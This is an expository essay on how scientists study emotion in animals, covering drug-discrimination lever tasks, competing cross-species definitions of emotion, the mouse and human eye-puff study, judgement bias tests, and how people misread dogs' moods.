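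With only two levers, a rat may choose the drug lever just because it feels unusual. Gauvin, Briscoe and colleagues (1996), in *Three-Choice Chlordiazepoxide, Saline, and Pentylenetetrazole Discrimination in Rats*, made this less likely by adding a third lever for chlordiazepoxide, a drug that reduces anxiety, so that a rat in an unusual state had two drug levers to choose from. They exposed rats to the odour that other rats leave when given electric shocks. After smelling the odour alone, rats sometimes chose the pentylenetetrazol lever. When they had also spent 15 minutes near blood from shocked rats, they chose only that lever. This happened only when the odour and blood came from rats of their own strain, so they weren't just reacting to a strong smell.

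### What the animals were sorting by

The clearest objection to these experiments is that pentylenetetrazol promotes seizures as well as causing anxiety. *Drug discrimination models in anxiety and depression* (1990), a review, calls using the drug as a signal of anxiety misguided because researchers can't clearly separate the two effects. Fry and Carey's later experiment partly answers this objection. The anticonvulsant ethosuximide didn't stop pigs from recognising pentylenetetrazol, but diazepam did.

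The review's broader point is harder to answer. Animals trained to recognise drugs like diazepam respond in the same way to other drugs that act on the same receptors, but not to anti-anxiety drugs that act on certain serotonin receptors. If the animals were responding to relief from anxiety, they should treat both kinds of drug as the same. They seem instead to sort the drugs by how they act in the body. But defeat by another rat isn't a drug, so it must resemble pentylenetetrazol in the state it produces. That state might still be something broader than anxiety, such as high arousal. In *Cue dimensionality in the three-choice pentylenetetrazole-saline-chlordiazepoxide discrimination task* (1991), rats chose the pentylenetetrazol lever after high doses of cocaine or caffeine, which can make people anxious but are also stimulants.

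The experiments also don't show that the animals feel anything. According to *Preclinical models for evaluating psychedelics in the treatment of major depressive disorder*, the method *assumes* that a drug produces a state which the animal experiences and can connect with a lever. A rat that chooses correctly has detected some difference inside itself, but, as with blindsight, this doesn't prove that it experienced the difference.

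Carey and Fry claim that the levers give an animal "a direct means of expressing its own psychological state". They offer this as a partial answer to Marc Bekoff and colleagues, who had argued that people can't take an animal's point of view without bringing in their own. But people chose the drug, rewarded the animals for distinguishing it from salt water, and called its effects anxiety because of what human volunteers reported. The animals themselves extended the distinction to a new floor, a defeat or an odour, without any reward. This is evidence that the states share something the animals can detect, whatever it should be called.

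These results support Birch's expectation that animals can learn categories of their inner states, and they count against the view that grouping such states requires words. They don't favour Birch over Panksepp, who would expect the drug and the defeat to affect the same FEAR system. Barrett could also accept them, since a rat that connects defeat with a drug may be responding to similar bodily signals, but she would require much more abstraction before calling that a concept of fear.

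### Hunger as a signal

Animals can also learn to distinguish internal states that aren't caused by drugs, such as levels of hunger. Head, Jewett and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Oxytocin on Hunger Discrimination*, trained rats to press the left lever after 22 hours without food and the right lever after two. Fifteen correct presses earned a pellet, while 15 wrong ones put the rat in darkness for eight seconds. To pass, on eight out of ten days a rat had to make at least 80% of its presses, including those before the first pellet, on the correct lever. This took an average of 90 sessions, so the distinction was hard to learn.

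Hormones can change the rats' choices without changing the time since their last meal, so the rats do not seem to be relying only on that time. Head and colleagues report that ghrelin and neuropeptide Y, which increase appetite, made rats respond after two hours without food as if they had gone without it for much longer. In an earlier experiment, cholecystokinin, which reduces appetite, made hungry rats respond as if they had eaten recently, and so did a drink of sweetened condensed milk.

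The rats' choices didn't simply reflect how much they would eat, either. Oxytocin cut how much rich food rats ate by about a quarter to a third, but rats given oxytocin still pressed the lever for long deprivation when they had gone 22 hours without food. Head and colleagues conclude that oxytocin helps to end a meal without making a rat less hungry before it starts. If so, the lever test separated being less hungry from ending a meal sooner, which measuring food intake alone would not have done.

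A hungry animal is keener to get food, and in some tasks this could be mistaken for recognising hunger. *Gut vagal sensory signaling regulates hippocampus function through multi-order pathways* describes a design that separates the two. One group of rats receives sugar pellets only on days when they have been able to eat freely, and another only after 24 hours without food. If rats in the first group search for sugar more when they are full, they must be using fullness as a signal, because a keener appetite would make them search more when hungry.

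Few people would call hunger an emotion, and its causes in the body are fairly well known. In that respect it is closer to Birch's example of red than to his example of citrus. The anxiety experiments are a better test of his theory, because a drug, a defeat and the smell of a dead pig outwardly have so little in common.

### Shared receptors without shared categories

Birch uses colour as the simple case, in which the same receptors give everyone a basis for the same concepts. But Garside and colleagues' macaques had similar receptors and no detectable shared colour categories. Receptors may let animals form a category of red or green without causing all of them to do so. Colour concepts may therefore be more like smell concepts than Birch's comparison suggests. There may be many similarities on which to base a category, and something else, such as language or a practical need, may determine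 which ones a group of animals uses.

The same may be true of emotion. Two mice could have the same circuits for responding to cats and still group their inner states differently, so finding a shared circuit wouldn't establish a shared concept of fear. This is an inference from colour, and the drug experiments can't test it, because they reward every animal for learning the same distinction. The inference may also be wrong, because threats matter to every mouse, as the colour of an egg matters to every robin, so mice may well agree about them.

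The differences between individual animals fit either possibility. Ten of the 25 defeated rats didn't reach the 80% mark on the drug lever, and pigs with the same training reacted differently to the same floor. Some of these animals may not have been anxious, while others may have been as anxious as the rest but not have grouped that state with the drug's effects. To find out, experimenters would have to test each animal repeatedly in many situations and analyse its choices separately, as Garside and colleagues did with the monkeys' errors.

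## Definitions of emotion meant to hold for any species

In the drug experiments, the animals did the sorting, but people decided to call the state anxiety. Some researchers try to avoid such decisions by defining emotion without everyday emotion words. They list what a creature or its brain must do to count as having an emotion, then test people, mice or flies against the same list.

Paul and Mendl (2018), in *Animal emotion*, distinguish two kinds of definition. One kind, a *descriptive definition*, states how people ordinarily use a word, as a dictionary does. They define the English word "emotion" this way as a response with several components, generally centred on a conscious feeling. The response is always positive or negative, can be mild or intense, and usually concerns something that matters to the individual. Paul and Mendl find this definition useful for identifying a subject,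 but too focused on humans to apply clearly to animals, which can't report what they feel.

A *prescriptive definition* fixes what a word will mean in a theory or study. A kennel might define a "large dog" as one that weighs over 30 kilograms. The kennel chose that threshold, but anyone with a scale can then find out whether a dog is large. Researchers who define emotion prescriptively hope to answer "does a fly have emotions?" in the same way, by checking the fly against their definition.

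### Four features of an emotional state

*A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny* (Anderson and Adolphs, 2014) defines an emotion as an internal state of the central nervous system triggered by particular stimuli. The state causes behaviour, changes in the body and, in some creatures, feelings. These are effects of the emotion, not parts of it, so an animal could have the emotion without the feeling.

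One definition requires an emotional state to have four features, called "emotion primitives". The first is *valence*, which shows in behaviour when an animal approaches some things and withdraws from others. The second is *scalability*, meaning that a stronger stimulus produces a stronger or different response, as when an octopus hides from a distant threat but squirts ink and flees from a close one. The third is *persistence*, meaning that the state outlasts its cause. The fourth is *generalisation*, meaning that a state caused by one thing changes how the animal responds to others.

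Fruit flies show at least some of these features. According to Paul and Mendl, flies move about more after repeated puffs of air, and this lasts longer when the puffs are stronger or more numerous. Anderson and Adolphs would not conclude that the flies are afraid. They think researchers can study what emotions have in common without deciding whether a fly has fear, anger or any other human emotion.

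### What an animal will work for

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls defines emotions as "states elicited by rewards and punishers, that is, by instrumental reinforcers". A reward is anything an animal will work for, and a punisher is anything it will work to escape or avoid. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* attributes different emotions to different arrangements of rewards and punishers. Losing a reward, for example, leads to frustration or anger if the animal can do something about it and to sadness if it can't.

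The word "instrumental" excludes many creatures, because it means the animal must learn an arbitrary action for its result, as a rat learns to press a lever. A single-celled organism that swims towards food doesn't qualify, because it is only responding to chemicals in a way that evolution has fixed.

Mendl and Paul adapted this definition for research on animal welfare. As *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* explains, they define "animal affective states" instead of emotions, to distance their definition from the human word. Rewards cause positive states, as do the absence of punishers and signs that either is coming. Punishers cause negative states, as do the absence of rewards and signs that either is coming. The amount of work an animal will do indicates how strong the state is.

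It can be hard to tell whether an animal is working in the required sense. In one experiment, four-day-old chicks had to walk away from food to get it, and most failed. A chick that runs towards food may therefore be following a built-in tendency. Guinea pigs gave clearer evidence when they learned to turn their heads left or right when a buzzer sounded, and switched sides after the experimenters reversed the rule. In 2018, Paul and Mendl thought many animals could probably learn this way, but said nobody knew which birds, reptiles, fish or invertebrates would clearly pass such a test.

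A theory by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine gives a stricter version, in which the animal must also know what its action will bring. In one experiment, rats could press a lever for one kind of food or pull a chain for another. The experimenters then made one of the foods sickening. When the rats could choose again, they cut back mainly on the action that had produced that food, so they must have remembered which action went with which food.

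### Survival circuits instead of emotions

In *Rethinking the Emotional Brain*, LeDoux (2012) prefers to study what animals share with people without calling it emotion. All complex animals have what he calls *survival circuits*, which detect a challenge or an opportunity and organise the response. These include circuits for defence, nutrition, fluid balance, body temperature and reproduction.

These circuits don't correspond to emotion words, and LeDoux doesn't intend them to. His list has no circuit for anger, because an animal may attack to defend itself, to compete for a mate or to catch prey, and each involves a different circuit. It has no circuit for joy either. The circuits contribute to feelings only indirectly. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, LeDoux (2022) argues that people inherited a defensive survival circuit from earlier mammals, but that thinking in the cortex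 produces fear.

LeDoux thus asks which of the circuits found in other mammals also exist in people, reversing the usual question of which human emotions exist in other mammals.

### Capitals, inverted commas and "fear-like"

Other researchers keep the everyday words but mark them. Panksepp writes them in capitals, as in FEAR. Kent Berridge and colleagues put "liking" and "wanting" in inverted commas to leave open whether the animal is conscious of either. Paul, Sher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, use "fear-like" and "anxiety-like" for states that resemble human fear and anxiety in behaviour or physiology, whether or not they are conscious.

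Writers use these devices to warn readers not to assume a feeling, but the devices don't specify what a state must have to count as an emotion. Human fear is also still the standard for "fear-like". A prescriptive definition at least makes the standard explicit, so others can apply it or object to it.

### A puff of air to the eye

The definitions lead to different conclusions about the same experiment. In *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, Kauvar, Richman and colleagues (2025) blew puffs of air at the eyes of people and mice. They wanted an unpleasant but safe stimulus that they could time precisely and use in the same way on both species.

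Four healthy volunteers each had two sessions, one on salt water and one on ketamine, an anaesthetic that can make people feel detached from what is happening to them. In each session, they received 40 puffs of air to the eye, in blocks of eight. On salt water, they blinked at once, then kept their eyes partly closed for a while, and they described the puffs as unpleasant. On ketamine, they still blinked and noticed the puffs, but they squinted less and mostly didn't complain. The volunteers weren't told which drug they were getting, but they had all taken ketamine before and could probably tell.

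The mice also blinked and then squinted. Their squint grew over a series of eight puffs and faded slowly afterwards, and they became less interested in rewards. Ketamine reduced the squint but not the blink. Diazepam, which had blocked the effects of the anxiety-inducing drug in pigs, did not have this selective effect, so the squint may have little to do with anxiety.

Kauvar and colleagues also recorded activity across the brain, using fine probes in mice and electrodes that doctors had already implanted in people with epilepsy. In both species, a fast signal spread through most of the brain, and slower activity followed in fewer regions. Ketamine left the fast signal largely intact but shortened the slower activity. In people, neither an ordinary blink nor the sound of a puff aimed elsewhere produced the same pattern.

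A simple model accounts for much of what happened in the mice. Each puff quickly raises the level of a state in the brain, which then decays so that a share e^(−t/τ) remains after *t* seconds. The number τ sets how long the state lasts, and reducing it was enough to reproduce the effects of ketamine. If half the effect of one puff remains when the next arrives, eight puffs build up to almost twice the effect of one (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). If only a tenth remains, the brain still registers every puff, but the eight build up to only about 1.1 times the effect of one.

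The human recordings are less conclusive than the agreement between species suggests. Sixteen patients received the puffs. Kauvar and colleagues excluded two who had received ketamine in a different way, and of the other fourteen they kept only the seven whose squints shrank on ketamine and recovered afterwards. That was a reasonable way to look for brain activity that accompanies the change in squinting, but patients selected this way can't show how often ketamine has this effect.

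### Four verdicts on the mouse

The table shows how each definition applies to a mouse after a series of puffs. The last row gives Barrett's view.

| What an emotion is | Does the mouse have one? |
|---|---|
| A state with the four features | Apparently, judging by its behaviour |
| A state caused by something the animal will work to get or avoid | Probably, but squinting isn't work, so someone would have to test whether it learns an action to stop the puffs |
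| A conscious state | Unknown, although it has a survival circuit for defence |
| A state to which the creature applies an emotion concept | Only if it has such a concept |

Adolphs helped devise the four features, but he isn't convinced that the mice or the people had an emotion. In The Transmitter's *Eye puffs prompt separable sensory, affective brain responses in mice, people* (2025), he asks whether an unpleasant picture, sound or smell would produce the same brain activity, and whether a signal that merely predicts a puff would also produce it.

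His doubts show that "generalisation" can mean two things. The mice generalised in the sense that one stimulus affected several kinds of behaviour: air puffs to the eye made them drink less of a nutritional shake. But Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, also expects many stimuli to lead to one state, as a tiger, a bear and a person with a gun can all cause fear. An experiment that uses only air puffs can't test this. Adolphs now also excludes startle and pain from the emotions, because they are not differentiated enough, and hunger, because it isn't about anything in the animal's surroundings.

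LeDoux denies that any experiment could show that a mouse has an emotional state comparable to a human one. Karl Deisseroth, the study's senior researcher, replies that his team tested people alongside mice because of this difficulty, and that the people described an emotional response. Those descriptions are good evidence about the people, but extending the conclusion to mice also requires assuming that similar behaviour and brain activity go with similar feelings.

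Barrett has a different objection. In Central Florida Public Media's *To get from experience to emotion, the brain hits 'sustain'* (2025), she points out that sustained brain signals also occur when people concentrate or remember, and that ketamine interferes with those states too. Some of the study's results support her. In mice, a neutral tone also produced lasting activity, though for less time than a puff did, and ketamine reduced that activity too. One person on ketamine said of the puffs, "I wasn't really there paying attention to it", which could describe a loss of attention as easily as a loss of emotion.

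Kauvar and colleagues accept that the same pattern may occur in processes as different as vision and emotion. They argue that an emotion needs lasting activity, which could be true even if many other processes need it too. In an article by Stanford University (2025), Deisseroth adds that a pattern that has survived so much evolution is probably important. But it might be important for attention or memory, so the brain activity alone can't show that the state is an emotion.

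### Are the definitions too broad?

In The Transmitter's *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* (2025), the psychologist Nicole Rust asked 13 experts what to do about the field's conflicting terms. One would call the response to an air puff "affective" and reserve "emotion" for something more elaborate, such as getting angry with the person blowing the air. Another argued that "emotion" is too broad to have scientific value.

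The four features cover many animal states, perhaps even those of the roundworm, which approaches some smells and avoids others. Adolphs excludes many other reactions, such as the escape responses of crayfish, in which a few neurons trigger one fixed movement, because they are generally all-or-nothing and soon over. The courtship displays of birds are a borderline case, since the state behind them persists but hardly varies in strength. Adolphs concedes that where to draw the line may be "more a matter of convention than scientific discovery".

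A broad term can still be useful. "Vision" covers both eagles and flies, and biologists have learned a lot by comparing them. But the definitions differ on what belongs in the category. Rolls counts any state that a reward produces, whereas Adolphs thinks the brain's reward system may be better described as a system for motivation and learning. One of Rust's experts would even include hunger, because a picture of a pizza can make people hungry whether or not they need food.

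### Do they change the subject?

If fear is a feeling, as LeDoux holds, a definition that leaves out feelings does not define fear. One expert in the survey thinks this mistake has hindered the search for psychiatric drugs. For decades, researchers looked for these drugs by measuring freezing and avoidance in animals, but people seek treatment because they feel bad, and the search failed to produce effective new treatments for emotional disorders.

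Paul and Mendl want to study the parts of emotion that researchers can measure in any species, as a first step towards understanding what animals feel. They don't claim that these parts cover everything people mean by "emotion". Rust notes that memory researchers already work this way. If a monkey looks longer at a new picture than at one it has seen before, researchers count this as recognition memory without asking whether the monkey consciously remembers anything.

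*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* compares studying emotions from the outside to testing for colour blindness, which can reveal how someone's vision differs from ours without letting us share the experience. The comparison supports this approach, but only partly, because nobody doubts that a colour-blind person sees something, whereas it is uncertain whether a fly feels anything.

Adolphs offers evidence that there is something to study apart from concepts. A patient known as SM, who had lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain, handled snakes and spiders without apparent fear and didn't learn to fear a signal that something unpleasant was coming. Yet she could describe what frightens people and how they act when afraid. She had a concept of fear but seemed to lack the state. Her case shows that the concept isn't enough for fear, but it doesn't refute premise 3, which says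 that the concept is *necessary*. She also seemed to lack the feeling of fear, so her case can't separate the state from conscious experience, and LeDoux disputes that separation.

### Is "emotion" a useful category for science?

One of Rust's experts thinks researchers should first have settled whether the everyday category of emotion is scientifically useful. It is useful if the states that ordinary people call emotions all share something that other states lack. If they don't, researchers should revise the category, split it up or abandon it. The expert complains that many researchers take the category's usefulness for granted.

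A prescriptive definition can't guarantee that outcome. Someone could define a "glorp" as anything blue that weighs less than a kilogram, and find many glorps without learning anything about the world. The four features would be more informative if they tended to occur together for a reason. *Examining affective structure in chickens* treats this as an open question, since some unpleasant events might have mild but lasting effects, and others strong but brief ones. If the features do vary independently, researchers may learn more by studying each one separately than by asking whether an animal has all four.

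The expert who finds "emotion" too broad also thinks that mental terms don't match the organisation of the brain. Its regions are so densely connected that no part is devoted to emotion rather than thinking or motivation. The terms can also lead to circular explanations, in which a structure is counted as part of the "emotional brain" because it is involved in fear, and fear is counted as emotional because it involves that structure.

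Adolphs agrees that anatomy can't mark exactly where an emotional state ends, because the central structures all send signals to one another. But a definition based on what a state does needn't refer to a single part of the brain, just as "tree" needn't refer to a single line of descent. A fly and a mouse might both have lasting, scalable states that steer their behaviour, even if different mechanisms produce them. The objection is more damaging to basic emotion theory, which predicts particular mechanisms for particular emotions.

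### Is valence a human construction too?

Marco Viola, in his commentary on *Constructing nonhuman animal emotion*, argues that inferring valence from an animal's behaviour is no safer than inferring fear, for two reasons. Researchers established valence and arousal as features of human experience largely by asking people how they felt, which they can't do with mice. Researchers have also had no more success locating valence and arousal in scans of people's brains than locating fear or anger.

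This is a good objection to treating valence as a feeling that researchers can infer from behaviour, but it is much weaker against the work-based definition, which doesn't rely on what people report. Suppose a mouse learns to press a lever that stops the air puffs, and keeps pressing when the experimenters require ten presses instead of one. The puffs are then a punisher for that mouse, even if every person who tried them enjoyed them. A bacterium that swims away from acid, which Bliss-Moreau gives as an example of responding to affective value, would fail the same test because it hasn't learned an arbitrary action.

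The test can also correct human expectations. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* points out that male emperor penguins fast as part of their yearly cycle and may not experience anything like chronic hunger, although people would expect an animal that hasn't eaten for weeks to be in a bad state. How hard a fasting penguin will work for food would be better evidence of its state than how a person imagines feeling in its place.

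Even so, people have chosen to group everything an animal works for as positive. The rats kept track of particular foods, since they cut back on one action when the food it earned became sickening. The experiment does not show that they also grouped the foods together as good things. But they did work for both foods, so the similarity is real, whether or not the rats used it.

### The choice of criteria and the facts about the animal

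In all these definitions, human researchers choose the criteria for what counts as an emotion, starting with people. Adolphs based his latest list partly on features that undisputed emotions share, and partly on what a creature would need to respond more flexibly than by reflex and faster than by planning. A scientist of another species might have started elsewhere and compiled a different list.

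That doesn't make the states human-made. Whether a mouse loses interest in rewards after a series of air puffs doesn't depend on any human word or agreement. But the same mouse can have an emotion by one definition and lack it by another, just as a dog can count as large at one kennel and not at another. Paul and Mendl accept that different definitions will produce different lists of emotional animals, and they value the definitions for revealing different layers of what people call emotion.

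The four features can apply to many species because they leave out what distinguishes one emotion from another. Finding all four in a mouse would therefore not show whether it was afraid, angry or disgusted.

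## Reading animals through human emotion words

People who ask whether a mouse is afraid have to start from the human word. In *Bridging the Gap*, Mendl, Neville and Paul describe three ways researchers apply what they know about human emotions to animals. Researchers can start from a human emotion concept, from the changes in body and behaviour that accompany an emotion in people, or from the situations that cause it. All three depend on human language, because researchers learned which changes and situations go with fear by asking people how they felt.

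### Concepts, signs and situations

A researcher can start from a human concept, such as regret, and look for something with the same structure in an animal. People feel regret when they learn that another choice would have turned out better. Rats can also make a choice and then find out that they passed up something better. When this happens, their behaviour changes and part of their frontal cortex becomes active. The same part is active in people who report regret. *Bridging the Gap* cites this as evidence of a "regret-like" state.

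The concept of guilt may have been less helpful. Many owners think a dog that has misbehaved looks guilty, but the animal welfare scientist Holly Molinaro suggests in ASU News' *Think you understand your dog?* (2025) that the dog may just be scared of more scolding. Starting from human concepts also makes it easy to miss any emotion that an animal has and people don't.

Bodily and behavioural signs of emotion sometimes mean much the same in other animals as in people. Many mammals lick their lips and stick out their tongues rhythmically when they taste something pleasant, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter, much as people do. But people often mistake a monkey's bared teeth for a happy smile. Kret and colleagues describe rhesus macaques that frequently bared their teeth when they saw a person in a lab coat holding a catching net. The macaques' noses also became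 colder, which suggests they were not at all happy.

Situations carry over best from humans to another species when researchers consider what makes them good or bad for that species. Many people are afraid when alone in an unfamiliar place in the dark, presumably because such places were dangerous for our ancestors. Rats are nocturnal and live in burrows, so bright, open spaces are dangerous for them. Researchers therefore expect a rat to be afraid in a brightly lit arena and treat its behaviour there as a possible sign of fear.

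The same reasoning fails when people misjudge what an animal needs. Polar bears and male emperor penguins fast for part of every year and may not suffer from hunger, according to *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*. People can also misjudge how an animal feels about danger. Some fish swim up to predators to inspect them, and may find this rewarding.

Researchers can combine the routes. People tend to report fear when something is sudden, unfamiliar and unpredictable, so one group exposed sheep to events that varied in these respects. A sudden event made the sheep startle and raised their heart rate, while an unfamiliar one made them turn towards it. A researcher who calls either response fear has to assume that these features produce the same emotions in sheep as in people.

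### Training a rat to be an optimist or a pessimist

People in a bad mood tend to expect the worst when something is ambiguous. In 2004, Harding, Paul and Mendl used this to develop the judgement bias test, now one of the most popular ways to study emotion in animals.

Researchers taught rats to press a lever for food when they heard one tone and to leave it alone when they heard another, because pressing it then would bring 30 seconds of white noise. The food tone might be at 2 kilohertz and the noise tone at 4, according to *A spatial judgement task to determine background emotional state in laboratory rats* (Burman, Parker and colleagues, 2008). Some of the rats then spent nine days in unpredictable housing, where they might find their cage tilted, their bedding damp or a stranger inside, while the rest stayed in predictable housing. All the rats then heard tones in between, at 2.5, 3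 and 3.5 kilohertz, which brought neither food nor noise.

In this experiment on only nine rats, those in unpredictable housing were slower to press the lever after the food tone and the ambiguous tones closest to it. They also tended to press it less often, though this difference could have been due to chance. They ate as quickly as the other rats and were just as active, so hunger or sluggishness probably doesn't explain the delay.

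*Tackling challenges* suggests that mood might have this effect because it summarises the animal's recent experience. An animal that has had many good experiences recently can reasonably expect more of them. In statistical terms, mood acts as a prior, which the animal combines with the evidence from the tone.

A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose that one rat begins with a 60% expectation of food and another with a 40% expectation. Suppose also that a tone of 2.5 kilohertz sounds four times as likely to be the food tone as the noise tone, that 3 kilohertz sounds equally likely to be either, and that 3.5 kilohertz sounds four times as likely to be the noise tone. Multiplying each rat's prior odds by the odds from the tone gives these chances of food:

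| Tone | Rat that began at 60% | Rat that began at 40% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2.5 kHz | 86% | 73% |
| 3 kHz | 60% | 40% |
| 3.5 kHz | 27% | 14% |

If a rat gains *R* from food and loses *C* from noise, pressing the lever is worthwhile when the chance of food is above *C*/(*R* + *C*). When food and noise matter equally, the threshold is 50%, and the two rats behave differently only at 3 kilohertz. When noise matters three times as much as food, the threshold is 75%, and they differ only at 2.5 kilohertz. A difference between groups may therefore appear at one ambiguous tone and not at others.

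The example also shows a weakness in the test. A rat that expects food 60% of the time will press the lever at 3 kilohertz if food and noise matter equally, but not if noise matters twice as much, because the threshold is then 67%. If the unpredictable housing had only made rats more sensitive to noise, they might have seemed pessimistic without expecting noise any more often. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* raises the possibility that an experience could also shift an animal's whole pattern of responses along the scale of tones, which would change its response to the middle tones even if its expectations stayed the same.

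### Seventy-one studies of judgement bias

Burman and colleagues adapted the test to use places instead of sounds. They kept 24 rats for seven weeks in cages with shelters, nesting material and things to chew, then took these items away from half of them. The rats learned that a pot in one part of an arena contained food they could reach, while a pot 80 centimetres away did not. When the pot was placed at one of three positions in between, the two groups differed only at the position closest to the place without reachable food, where the rats that had lost the items responded more pessimistically.

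*Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals* (Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues, 2020) combined 459 results from 71 studies of 22 species to test whether such findings hold up. Animals in better conditions responded more optimistically, but the overall effect was small. It was larger when Lagisz and colleagues left out the cues used in training, which is reasonable because those cues aren't ambiguous. It was also larger when they used only the cue at which the groups in each study differed most, but choosing the biggest differences tends to exaggerate any effect.

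Lagisz and colleagues also had to decide which animals were better off. They relied first on the original researchers' predictions. If there was no clear prediction, they considered whether the animals were known to avoid the treatment, and then what other studies had found. The small average effect therefore supports the test and the researchers' judgement together. If the researchers had often been wrong about which conditions were better, the results should not have leaned in the predicted direction.

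*Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks* lists repeated testing as another difficulty with the method. The ambiguous cues usually bring no reward, so an animal that meets them often enough may learn not to expect one. It will then seem to become more pessimistic, though it has only learned what the cues mean.

### Why the test can't tell fear from sadness

Even if the test works perfectly, it measures only valence. A frightened rat and a sad one are both in a negative state, so both should expect less from an ambiguous tone. The test can't show which human word suits either of them.

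Burman and colleagues hoped that such tests might eventually separate negative states such as anxiety and depression. If anxiety mainly made animals expect more punishment and depression mainly made them expect less reward, the two might affect responses at different ends of the scale. But in the made-up example, where a difference appears also depends on how much the animal dislikes the noise. Human studies don't give a clear pattern to look for either. According to *A Review of Translational Behavioral Assays in Depression Research*, people with anxious traits and people with depressed traits both tend to interpret ambiguous cues more negatively, and nobody has validated the human version of the test in patients with depression.

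Measuring arousal as well would help somewhat. Many mammals call faster and at a higher pitch when they are more aroused, so a researcher could try to distinguish terror from gloom. Fear and anger would remain hard to tell apart, because both are usually negative and high in arousal. To separate them, a researcher would need to know what the animal was trying to do, such as get away from something or drive it off.

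### What people see in a dog

Most people who say that an animal is happy or afraid haven't tested it. They think they can tell by looking.

To study how people make these judgements, Molinaro and the psychologist Clive Wynne filmed Oliver, a 14-year-old pointer-beagle mix, in situations they expected him to like or dislike. According to Science News' *You might be reading your dog’s moods wrong*, they showed the films to 400 students, with and without the surroundings. When Oliver appeared on a black background, the students on average couldn't tell whether he was happy or sad. With the surroundings visible, their ratings matched the situations.

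In a second experiment, Molinaro and Wynne edited the films so that Oliver seemed to be reacting to something else. In one, he appeared to look at a toy when he had really been looking at a vacuum cleaner. The 513 participants generally rated him as happy in pleasant scenes and sad in unpleasant ones, whatever he was doing. Yet most believed they were judging his behaviour, according to Faunalytics' *People Judge Dog Emotions By Situations, Not Signals*.

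It is often sensible to consider the situation. Molinaro and Wynne used it to decide when Oliver was happy, since they had no other way to know. The first experiment therefore can't show whether the students missed something in his behaviour or whether there was little to see. The second is better evidence of error, because people gave opposite ratings to the same few seconds of behaviour depending on what Molinaro had put beside it, and the ratings can't both be right.

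The dog researcher Zsófia Virányi objects that one dog can't show how well people read dogs in general. She adds that dogs with floppy ears, like Oliver, are harder to read than dogs with pointed ears that move more. People may also be looking in the wrong place. *Tackling challenges* describes an eye-tracking study in which people looked mainly at the heads of both dogs and other people, while most of the dogs looked more at bodies.

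Experience with dogs doesn't reliably make people better at reading their emotions. Wan, Bolger and Champagne (2012), in *Human Perception of Fear in Dogs Varies According to Experience with Dogs*, showed videos to 2,163 people and found that those with more experience were better at identifying fear, though not happiness. But in Oliver's study, people with more experience were less likely to notice negative states. The two studies had different standards for a correct answer. Wan and colleagues compared answers with the opinion of a panel of dog professionals, so their result may partly show that experienced people learn to see dogs as professionals do.

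People's own moods sometimes affect how they read a dog's emotions. Molinaro and Wynne (2025), in *Paw-spective shift*, used photographs to put people in a good, neutral or bad mood before showing them clips of three dogs. Photographs of people, objects and landscapes changed the viewers' moods but not their ratings of the dogs. When the photographs were of dogs, people in a good mood rated the dogs in the clips as sadder than people in a bad mood did. One possible reason is that an ordinary dog looks sad after a very happy one, but Molinaro and Wynne don't think existing accounts of such contrasts fully fit their results. The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings.

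### From a resemblance to a cause

Barrett's "mental inference fallacy" is the error of assuming that a particular behaviour always goes with a particular feeling. Freezing shows that a mouse feels afraid only if it reliably indicates fear in people and the same connection holds in mice. We can't safely assume the first condition, because people's behaviour when they are afraid varies too much.

The animal welfare scientist Françoise Wemelsfelder argues that observers don't need to infer an animal's feelings, because they can see them directly in how it behaves, for example in whether it moves tensely or calmly. She has developed methods for people to rate these qualities systematically. But the ratings of Oliver show how easily something other than the animal's behaviour can influence an impression that seems direct.

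Facial pain scales, often called grimace scales, try to avoid the fallacy by starting from a known cause of pain. Researchers compare the faces of animals that have just had surgery, or have a painful illness such as foot rot, with those of animals that have neither, and score the features that differ. A sheep's face doesn't have to look pained to a person, because researchers already know that foot rot is painful. Such scales exist for mice, rats, rabbits, cows, sheep and piglets.

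The method still assumes that the cause hurts. That is fairly safe for surgery, but an operation also involves handling, drugs and a strange place, any of which might change an animal's face. Testing whether a painkiller makes the expression disappear would be a useful check. Researchers also disagree about whether facial expressions only reveal a state or evolved partly as signals to others. If they are signals, an animal might hide its pain when showing it would be dangerous.

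Researchers can also interpret animal sounds by starting from what causes them. Rats make calls at about 50 kilohertz, too high for people to hear, when they play or have sex, and calls at about 22 kilohertz when another rat defeats them. Nobody would have found these calls by looking for a resemblance to humans. But one type of 50-kilohertz call also occurs during fights, so even a sign that researchers have tested against causes can have more than one meaning.

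One team trained a program to distinguish the faces of mice in situations the researchers expected to cause fear, pleasure or sickness. Such a program learns from labels people chose for the situations, so it can learn which face goes with "fear" without showing that "fear" is the right word.

### Two opposite errors

A person who mistakes a macaque's bared teeth for a smile is anthropomorphising, or attributing human characteristics to animals. The primatologist Frans de Waal introduced the word "anthropodenial" for the opposite error, refusing to recognise characteristics that animals share with people. Mariska Kret, Jorg Massen and de Waal point out that people once made a similar mistake about newborn babies, operating on them without anaesthetic in the belief that they had no feelings.

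Trying not to read human feelings into animals can lead researchers to overlook feelings the animals do have. Kret and colleagues imagine a chimpanzee that sees a snake, gives soft alarm calls and carefully moves out of the way. *Cognitive parsimony* means explaining this behaviour by the simplest mental process that could produce it, which might not involve any feeling. *Evolutionary parsimony* means choosing the explanation that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. People and chimpanzees are close relatives and both back away from snakes, so it is simpler to suppose that similar processes are at work in both than that each species evolved its own.

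Kret and colleagues prefer evolutionary parsimony for the chimpanzee but would use cognitive parsimony for a fruit fly. They acknowledge that there is no clear rule for how closely related two species must be for evolutionary parsimony to apply. A mouse is somewhere in between, so the two principles don't settle whether the greater risk is anthropomorphism in calling it afraid or anthropodenial in refusing to.

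Kret and colleagues separate emotions, which researchers can study through behaviour, hormones, heart rate and decisions, from feelings, which are private in people as well as animals. Nobody knows exactly what a neighbour's fear is like, and people sometimes visit a therapist to find out what they themselves feel. Kret and colleagues therefore want researchers to concentrate on what they can measure in both people and animals. They agree with the philosopher Kristin Andrews that inventing separate emotion words for animals makes it needlessly hard to compare them with people.

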